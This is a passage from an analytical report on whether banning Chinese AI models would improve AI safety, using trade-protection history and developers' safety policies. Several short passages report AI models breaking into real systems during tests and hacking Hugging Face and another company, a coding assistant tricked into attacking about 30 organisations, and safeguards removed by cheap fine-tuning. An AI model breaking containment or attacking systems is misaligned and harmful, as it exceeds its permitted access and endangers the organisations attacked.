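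In the working version of their study, McManus and Schaur (2014) estimated that Chinese competition caused between 62,000 and 90,000 extra injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7 percent of all cases in manufacturing. They found no significant effect at the largest factories.

Their explanation is that a company close to failure cares less about the future cost of an injury today, such as higher insurance premiums or a bad reputation. In simplified form:

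expected cost of an injury = c / (r + d + q)

Here c is the initial yearly cost, r is the interest rate, d is the rate at which the cost fades and q is the yearly chance that the company closes. With c at $10,000, r at 5 percent and d at 20 percent, the expected cost of an injury is about $33,300 for a company with a 5 percent yearly chance of closing. If that chance rises to 25 percent, the expected cost falls to $20,000, so managers have less reason to spend time on safety and more reason to push for output.

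This is the best support for the idea that protection could make AI safer. A developer that expects to run out of money has little to fear from a lawsuit three years away. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most leading AI laboratories have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate, so even large developers may behave somewhat like struggling factories. But a ban would help only if it brought them enough money to improve their chances of survival.

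Other economists reached the opposite result from the same government injury records. Lai, Lu and Ng (2019), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety of the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, compared whole industries and regions. They attribute to import competition about 12 percent of the fall in injuries and illnesses in American manufacturing, from 12.7 per 100 full-time workers in 1991 to 4.4 in 2011. Dangerous jobs moved abroad faster than safe ones. In the two years after the United States put a tariff on Chinese tyres in 2009, injury rates at American tyre plants rose relative to those in similar industries.

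The two studies may be measuring different effects. McManus and Schaur followed individual factories, where managers under pressure could cut corners on safety, while Lai and colleagues also captured changes in which jobs remained. Their average results still conflict, and economists have not settled which is right. The tyre case suggests that protection can also increase danger by moving risky work into the protected country. In AI, this could happen if a ban led American companies to release stronger open-weight models, whose safeguards users could remove as they do with Chinese models.

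### Old ships under the Jones Act

Protection can also make safer equipment too expensive to buy. Under the Jones Act of 1920, only ships built, owned and crewed by Americans may carry cargo between American ports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* (2019), American ships cost 20 percent more than foreign ones in 1922, twice as much in the 1950s and three times as much by the 1990s. By 2019 an American tanker cost about four times the world price, and a container ship perhaps five times.

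High prices discourage owners from replacing old ships. Suppose a new ship would save its owner $5 million a year in fuel and repairs. It would pay for itself in eight years at a world price of $40 million, but in 32 years at four times that price. Owners elsewhere usually scrap ships after 15 to 20 years. In 2007, almost two-thirds of the ocean-going Jones Act fleet was at least 21 years old. That share had fallen to about a third by 2018, after an oil boom and stricter emission rules led owners to order new ships. The fleet shrank from 434 ships in 1950 to 93 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Shipbuilding to Improve Domestic Supply Chains* (2025).

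One of the older ships, the El Faro, was built in 1975. It sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people on board. Because of the ship's age, the rules required only open lifeboats, while ships from 1983 or later had to carry closed ones. According to Professional Mariner's *El Faro*, investigators concluded that open lifeboats would not have protected the crew adequately even if the crew had launched them.

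The ship's age was not the main cause, however. In *Sinking of the Freight Vessel El Faro*, the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blames the captain first, for failing to avoid the storm, use the latest weather information and muster the crew in time. It also lists weak oversight by the owner, flooding through an open hatch, the loss of engine power and the unsuitable lifeboats. The Jones Act made the ship expensive to replace, but a newer one could also have sailed into the hurricane. The Coast Guard's later findings are therefore stronger evidence about protection than the accident is. The Coast Guard told Congress that other American ships were in substandard condition and that part of the fleet was almost three times as old as the world average.

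Canada is a better test of how protection affected the age of ships. While it charged a 25 percent tariff on new foreign-built ships, its Great Lakes fleet added none, and its newest vessel was built in 1985. Canada repealed the tariff in 2010, and by 2019 foreign yards had built more than 35 new ships for the lakes. The American fleet there, still under the Jones Act, remained old.

The Jones Act has also pushed shippers towards riskier ways of moving cargo. Many use seagoing barges, which are cheaper but handle rough seas worse and sail closer to the coast, where they may be more likely to run aground. The American fleet has no tankers for liquefied petroleum gas. One energy company has asked to move ethane, a flammable gas, by rail from Philadelphia to the Gulf Coast, and the attorneys general of 13 states and the District of Columbia have objected on safety grounds.

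Shipyards were protected, but the danger was to sailors and others who depended on their customers' ships. South Koreans who had to install insecure banking software were in a similar position. In AI, the people at risk would be those who rely on software that a company could have checked or defended better with a banned model.

### What AI developers promise about their rivals

Developers' own policies show more directly how competition affects AI safety. In its original safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

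Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

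The policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads in building one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will at least match them. Under the third commitment, if a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay.

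A foreign-model ban would be unlikely to trigger any of these three commitments, none of which distinguishes between foreign and domestic rivals. Chinese laboratories could still build models that Americans were barred from using, and OpenAI and Google would still be close behind, so the ban could not give Anthropic a clear lead. It also would not make any competitor's safeguards stronger.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment. Critics feared a race to the bottom, according to Fortune (2025). This clause also applies whatever the rival's nationality, and a ban could affect it even less than Anthropic's commitments, because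 a Chinese developer could still release a dangerous model worldwide.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned run of one kind on hold. It did this after finding that a coming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and after another of its models broke into Hugging Face. Rivals in both countries carried on, so competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down. OpenAI's own serious accident and test results seem to have mattered more than competition.

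Chinese releases put some pressure on American developers, as the launches within days of Kimi K3 suggest. But each leading American company's strongest rivals are the other American companies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. A safety rule for all American developers would address the domestic pressure, which a ban on foreign models would leave in place. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge every leading developer's safety case and that countries align their standards.

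### Open models that can hack

Another safety argument for a ban, which does not depend on anyone's profits, is that Chinese developers are giving away models that can help attackers.

The evidence that these models can hack has grown quickly. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the score comes from a single test, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

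Two months later, an American developer rated Zhipu's newest model about level with Mythos Preview at building attacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Mythos Preview, an American model, had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. These reports describe different tests, so they can't be used to measure how fast Chinese models improved, but they make it hard to argue that open-weight models are too weak to matter.

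A closed model gives its developer a chance to intervene against misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group with Chinese state backing that had tricked its coding assistant into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service, whereas if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring their use.

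A ban in the United States would not stop attackers abroad from using the model. It might deter some unskilled criminals who rely on American hosts, but others would use foreign hosts, where American investigators would see less.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this displacement could make restrictions counterproductive unless users have a supervised alternative. His evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey covered company rules rather than national laws and counted suspicions as well as evidence, so it shows that people evade bans but not how many would evade this one.

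Closed models can also be tampered with. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They could do this because OpenAI let customers pay to train the model further. A rule about such services would apply to both American and Chinese models.

A ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey the law. Hugging Face, for example, relied on a Chinese model to analyse the break-in by an OpenAI model. Researchers who test Chinese models for hidden flaws would also have to stop, unless the law exempted them. Exemptions would remove much of this harm, but they don't always work. The Interior Department hardly used its exemption for firefighting drones. Under the Jones Act, customs officials refused waivers for foreign heavy-lift ships even when the Coast Guard and the offshore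 safety agency warned that this would be hazardous.

Some of the most serious recent incidents involved American models, which a ban on foreign models would not cover. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and Meta reported that its AI had hacked another company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment by the testers rather than any intention in the models. They add that attacks so far have mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Fixing those weaknesses protects against attackers whichever model they use.

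### The likely effect and the missing data

A ban would probably change safety spending by the leading American developers very little. In the airline and factory studies, extra profit mattered mainly for smaller or struggling companies, and the leading developers would still have to compete with each other. The main reason to doubt this prediction is that those developers have debts. The extra profit could be more useful to a small American developer of open-weight models, if the companies hosting its models left it any. Confidence in all of this is low, because the evidence comes from industries with clearer dangers and stricter inspectors.

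There is better reason to think that a general ban on downloads would make computers slightly less safe overall, because defenders and researchers would lose the models while attackers kept them. A narrower rule for power grids or defence contractors could still improve safety by keeping out hidden flaws, and it would burden defenders much less.

AI developers hold the most useful missing data. Regular figures on each developer's profits, and on the money and computing power it puts into safety, would show whether the two rise together. Comparing how long each developer tests its models with the dates of rivals' releases would show whether Chinese or American launches cause more haste. Developers could also disclose each time they relax a safeguard because of a rival, and name the rival.

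Investigators of hacking attacks would need to report which model the attacker used and who hosted it. If several countries adopted bans at different times, researchers could then compare the change in attacks after each ban with the change in countries that had none.

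## Why some restrictions last and others are dropped

The infant-industry argument works only if protection ends, and a security ban harms users more the longer it lasts. The American duty on Japanese laptop screens lasted less than two years, while the Jones Act, which keeps foreign-built ships out of trade between American ports, is 106 years old. Economists explain such differences mainly by who gains and loses from a rule, and by how much those people know about their own gains and losses.

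### Few winners and many losers

The most familiar explanation for why restrictions last is that each producer gains far more from them than each buyer loses. Suppose a restriction costs each of 10 million buyers $10 a year. Five producers gain $16 million each, and the remaining $20 million is wasted. A producer can spend $1 million a year on lobbying and still come out $15 million ahead. Repeal would save each buyer only $10 a year, whether or not they campaigned for it, so almost nobody campaigns.

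The outcome changes if some buyers are large. If two companies together make half of all purchases, each loses $25 million a year and has more reason to lobby than any producer. Apple and IBM were in roughly this position when they fought the duty on screens.

### Voters who do not know whether they would gain

In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed that a restriction can survive even when most people would be better off without it. In their example, 100 people vote on repealing a restriction. Repeal would give 60 of them $200 each and cost the other 40 $200 each, a net gain of $4,000. Forty of the winners know they would gain, because they work in industries that would clearly benefit. The other 60 voters work in the protected industry, where 20 would find something better after repeal and 40 would lose, but nobody knows who would be in which group.

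Each of those 60 therefore has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing $200, for an expected loss of about $67. All 60 vote against repeal, and it fails.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 70 out of 100 people end up worse off, yet everyone votes in favour because each expects a small gain. Once people find out how they have fared, they can reverse the decision. But if voters reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so the restriction stays. Fernandez and Rodrik point to South Korea and Taiwan in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the change.

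Brazil's computer reserve is a partial exception, since Fernando Collor won the presidency while promising to phase it out. Smuggled machines may have helped, because they let Brazilian buyers see what the reserve was keeping off the market.

### Investments that depend on the rule

A restriction also creates its own supporters. EconoFact's *The Jones Act and the Cost of Shipping Between U.S. Ports* (2026) puts the price of three container ships under construction in Philadelphia at $330 million each, compared with at most $75 million for similar ships from Asia. A shipping company that might have opposed the Jones Act before buying one of these ships has a strong reason to defend it afterward. If Congress repealed the law the day after delivery, competitors could buy ships for $75 million, and the company could lose up to $255 million in resale value.

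The economist Antonio Ciccone made a related point in *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article of the same name. After a policy changes, people move into the activities the new policy favours. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome beforehand. Ciccone was writing about reforms that open trade, but the same reasoning applies to a new restriction.

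### The Jones Act

American law had barred foreign-owned ships from domestic trade since 1817, and the 1920 act restated the rule after a suspension during the First World War. Congress has repeatedly tightened the rule when shippers found ways around it. In 1891 a shipper sent 250 kegs of nails from New York to Los Angeles through Belgium, using foreign ships for both legs, according to the Congressional Research Service. A court found this legal, and Congress banned it in 1893. Other shippers sent goods bound for Alaska by rail to Vancouver, Canada, and loaded them onto foreign ships there. Senator Wesley Jones of Washington state wrote the 1920 wording to push that trade through Seattle.

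The Jones Act's cost is large in total but small for most people. EconoFact cites an estimate by Ryan Kellogg and Richard Sweeney that East Coast petrol would have cost 1.5 cents a gallon less in 2018–19 without the law. Fuel buyers there would have saved about $802 million in the year, or a few dollars each, while Gulf Coast buyers would have paid slightly more. Puerto Ricans lose much more per person, but Puerto Rico has no vote in Congress. In 2012, shipping a container from the mainland cost $3,063 to Puerto Rico and $1,503 to the neighbouring Dominican Republic.

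The security argument has also protected the Jones Act, which is supposed to preserve ships, crews and shipyards for wartime, but the evidence for that argument has weakened. In 2018 the general in charge of military sealift told Congress that the shrinking fleet "demands that we reassess our approach", although the head of the Maritime Administration credited the act with employing most American merchant sailors. The military planned to buy used foreign-built cargo ships because new American ones cost too much. Only one of the five yards that build major ships for the Navy and Coast Guard also builds commercial ships that qualify under the act.

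In 2026 the war with Iran raised fuel prices, and on 17 March the Trump administration waived the Jones Act for oil and some other cargoes, initially for 60 days. It has since extended the waiver three times, most recently to 14 February 2027, making it the longest in the law's history (Schuler (2026), in *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*). More than 50 Republicans had urged President Trump in the summer to let the waiver expire (Patteson (2026), in *Top House Republicans call for Jones Act waiver to expire*).

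The administration kept the waiver but made it harder to use. Since August, shipping companies have had to apply for each voyage, and officials check whether an American ship is available. The government granted about 300 waivers under the earlier blanket rules and about 48 under the stricter ones, according to MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026). Analysts told MarineLink that the waivers would cut petrol prices by only pennies a gallon.

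The Offshore Marine Service Association, which represents 170 companies, complained that investors now see that "the market for American vessels can disappear on the whim of a bureaucrat". Owners who have already paid for expensive ships make this argument. The waivers may actually help the law survive, because they reduce its cost when the public notices it most. EconoFact argues instead that a law worth suspending in a crisis would be worth suspending permanently.

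### The steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of 8 to 30 percent on most steel from Europe, Asia and South America. More than 30 American steel companies had declared bankruptcy in the previous four years, and the industry employed about 150,000 workers, many of them in states that would decide the next presidential election. Bush planned to keep the tariffs for three years but lifted them on 4 December 2003, after almost 21 months.

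The World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between governments, had ruled against the tariffs on 10 November, according to DW's *WTO Rules in Favor of EU in Dispute over U.S. Steel Tariffs* (2003). The European Union was ready to put $2.2 billion of duties on American goods. The goods at risk included Florida citrus fruit, textiles from the Carolinas, and motorcycles from Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*. Such retaliation turns a cost spread over many people into a serious loss for particular industries in particular states, which gives politicians there a reason to act. The European Union cancelled its duties within minutes of Bush's announcement.

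American steel users had been complaining too, because car-parts makers in Michigan and home-appliance makers were paying more for steel. The Los Angeles Times article *Steel Tariffs Unexpectedly Work Against White House* describes President Bush as having to choose between steel-producing and steel-consuming states, and a Pennsylvania steelworker warned that Bush had to keep the tariffs to win that state.

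The Bush administration gave a different reason for the decision, saying that the tariffs had worked. Steelmakers had earned $400 million in the first year of protection, after losing nearly $5 billion in the previous two years, and had closed 4 million tons of inefficient capacity. The legal text, Federal Register's *Proclamation 7741* (2003), refers only to "changed economic circumstances". The timing suggests that the European threat mattered more, although the steel industry's recovery made it easier to give way.

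The law also required the US International Trade Commission to report on the steel industry by the halfway point of the tariffs, which gave opponents a date to work towards. The report came out in September 2003. The Jones Act, by contrast, has no end date or scheduled review.

Lake and Liu (2025), in *Local Labor Market Effects of the 2002 Bush Steel Tariffs*, compared areas that relied on steel to different degrees and found that the tariffs did not raise employment in steelmaking areas. The tariffs did reduce jobs in steel-using industries for many years after Bush removed them, and factories that used a lot of steel closed permanently. A company that has closed cannot lobby for repeal, so a restriction that lasts longer than these tariffs did may gradually lose its opponents.

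### How often five-year reviews end a duty

Two laws are too few to show whether an end date makes much difference, but anti-dumping duties offer hundreds of cases. Since 1995, WTO rules have required governments to end such a duty after five years unless a review finds that dumping and harm to the domestic industry would probably continue or return. The duty therefore lapses by default, whereas an existing restriction usually stays until someone acts to remove it.

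*Global value chains and the removal of trade protection* (Bown, Erbahar and Zanardi, 2021) covers these decisions in the United States, the European Union and eight other economies. Governments ended about half of the duties that came up for a decision. In the smaller sample used for the main estimates, which covers 2000 to 2013, they ended 37 percent. The United States ended 30 percent, but only 15 percent of its duties on Chinese goods. American duties lasted 12 years on average, longer than those of any other economy in the study.

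If each five-year review ends a duty with probability p, the average duty lasts 5/p years, or about 17 years at 30 percent and 33 years at 15 percent. This formula overstates how long American duties last, partly because the smaller sample leaves out most of the duties that lapsed without a review. Even so, setting an end date clearly does not guarantee that a duty will end then, especially when the foreign supplier is Chinese.

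Some duties end because the companies they protect stop supporting them. Between July 1998 and December 1999, the US government began 309 five-year reviews of duties, and the Commerce Department ended 76 of the duties before the US International Trade Commission reached a decision, according to USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2009). The department generally does this when no American producer asks to keep the duty. It did so in only 27 of the 246 regular reviews that began between 2000 and August 2009. The earlier reviews covered many old duties, some of which probably had no active supporters left.

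Bown and colleagues also tested whether the parts in the foreign product matter. If an imported washing machine contains $200 worth of American parts, a duty that keeps out 100,000 machines costs American parts makers $20 million in sales, so they have a reason to oppose the duty.

A duty also reduces trade in parts, so cause and effect could run either way. To address this, Bown and colleagues used the growth of the foreign industry's exports to other countries to predict how much its use of domestic parts and services would grow. The five-year rule also helped, because neither companies nor officials could choose when a review took place. In high-income economies, a typical increase in domestic value (one standard deviation) made removal of the duty 9.3 percentage points more likely, compared with an average removal rate of 36 percent.

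*Global value chains have made countries remove some trade protection*, a VoxEU research summary, says that many American firms "simply no longer wanted the protection". Cray likewise asked Commerce to lift the duties on NEC's supercomputers after agreeing to sell them. The research found no such effect in emerging economies, and its data end in 2013, before the trade war that began in 2018, when Washington became much more willing to tax imports that contained American parts.

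### What ended or preserved the earlier restrictions

Most of the earlier restrictions ended for several reasons at once, so the sorting below is a matter of judgement.

| Force | Restrictions it probably helped to end or loosen | Restrictions that outlasted it |
|---|---|---|
| Organised users | Minimum prices for memory chips, screen duty, steel tariffs | Limits on DJI drones |
| Protected company no longer wants the rule | Screen duty, supercomputer duties | None |
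| Foreign threats or bargains | Steel tariffs, France's ban on British textiles | Brazil's computer reserve |
| Technical change | South Korea's phone software rule and its legal requirement for bank certificates | Korean banks' own software requirements |
| End date in the rule | Memory-chip agreement, Brazil's computer reserve | Many anti-dumping duties |

Foreign threats had the least consistent effect. Bush lifted his steel tariffs under threat of retaliation, but Brazil kept its computer market reserve when Reagan threatened tariffs on its orange juice and aircraft. Bush's tariffs had also divided American industry and had only 15 months left to run.

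Restrictions with a security rationale have lasted best. The Jones Act, the rules against Huawei and the limits on DJI drones are all still in force, and the drone limits have become stricter. China's exclusion of foreign online services, which serves political control as well as security, has lasted since 2010.

Whether a restriction lasts depends partly on who can end it. Cray could ask the Commerce Department to lift the duties that protected it, but no company can withdraw an order that officials issued on security grounds. Officials also have more reason to keep a ban than to lift it. People will blame them if they lift it and a hacker then exploits the foreign product, but nobody will blame them for startups that never formed because of the ban. Much of the evidence for security bans is also classified, so opponents cannot easily show that a danger has passed.

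A security rationale does not always make a restriction last. The defence argument for American supercomputers did not keep the duties in place after Cray lost interest in them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited the danger of hacking when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, but it reversed the order in less than three weeks. The harm from that order was unusually concentrated, because Anthropic, a leading American company, switched off its two best products in response.

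### The campaign against a ban on Chinese models

American opponents of a ban published two open letters within eight days of Moonshot announcing Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies sent the first on 22 July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others sent the second two days later, urging Washington to preserve access to open-weight models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). American computer makers, by contrast, took three years to set up their own lobby after the memory-chip agreement raised their costs.

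Many of the signatories have a direct commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta has published open models of its own. This resembles Bown and colleagues' finding about domestic parts. Chinese developers paid for some of the American value in their models by buying Nvidia chips and, reportedly, training data from American companies. According to American agencies, they also took some value without permission through distillation. Value taken this way creates opponents among American developers rather than supporters.

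Anthropic, which might be expected to gain from a ban, did not sign the large companies' letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban. He would keep lower-risk open models available, require stronger testing of models that could cause serious harm, tighten controls on chips and act against large-scale extraction of American models' outputs. Rules based on capability would also cover American open models, so they would not discriminate by country but could still restrict Anthropic's competitors.

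OpenAI's position is less clear. The Atlantic Council reports that the company's head of strategic futures warned of "full AI communism", but one official's phrase does not establish that the company wants a ban. A company's view of openness can also change with its business. In 2000 Microsoft's chief executive said that the free operating system Linux had "the characteristics of communism", but in 2026 Microsoft was defending open models.

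Partial restrictions can do lasting harm even when the campaign for a full ban fails. The Atlantic Council article cites earlier campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021 as reassuring examples, since neither led to an outright ban in the United States. The encryption example is less reassuring because US export limits lasted long enough to push South Korea into requirements that still affect its banks.

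Talks with Beijing have so far held back some measures. The administration delayed putting DeepSeek on the Entity List to avoid friction, although committee approval normally leads to a listing, as Stan notes. In late July American officials were considering sanctions on Chinese developers accused of improper distillation, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But diplomacy did not stop the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek in October. Beijing seems to have more influence over measures that hurt its companies' trade than over what American agencies buy.

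### How long a ban would probably last

The likely losers from a ban know who they are before it takes effect. Airbnb, DoorDash and many startups already use Chinese models and have enough at stake to justify lobbying. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument therefore suggests that today's access will tend to last. Once a ban had been in place for several years, the same argument would apply to the ban, because the people who would gain from repeal would include founders of companies that did not yet exist. American developers and investors would also have built businesses that depend on the ban, as American drone companies have begun to do since the FCC restricted foreign drones.

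Companies that had switched would also have less reason to campaign against the ban. In the earlier example, a firm that moved from Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol paid $60,000 to adapt its software and then $41,000 more each year than before. If the ban ended, the firm could spend another $60,000 to return to a similar Chinese model and would recover that in about a year and a half. A firm that moved from GLM-5.2 to Grok 4.5 would save nothing by going back, since Grok was slightly cheaper, and would probably not lobby unless it wanted to run the model itself again.

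Fast turnover of models could make a restriction more or less likely to last. A rule that names a company or a model soon goes out of date. Homeland Security published its order against DeepSeek 21 months after R1's release, and the order would not by itself stop an agency from choosing Kimi K3. A rule against every model from China would cover future models automatically and so last longer. If American open-weight models caught up, users would stop caring about the ban and nobody would bother to repeal it. If they fell further behind, the price gap would grow quickly, and developers could see it on public marketplaces such as OpenRouter, much as Brazilians could see the price of a smuggled PC. American companies that compete abroad would probably be the first to complain.

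A purchasing ban for federal agencies would probably last longest. It has a security rationale, costs private companies little and gives few people a reason to fight it. A general prohibition has powerful opponents, so Congress is less likely to pass one and more likely to weaken it if it does. The Jones Act and the drone rules suggest that the prohibition would stay in law but be weakened through waivers and exemptions. Large companies with lawyers would obtain these more easily than small startups and university laboratories.

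Congress could improve the chances of repeal by writing an end date into any ban, so that supporters would have to argue for renewing it. The five-year period for anti-dumping duties would be far too long for AI, because several generations of models would be released and replaced before the first review. A yearly review would suit AI better, but American open-weight developers would be unsure whether their protected market would last, and investors might then not fund the new models the ban was supposed to encourage.
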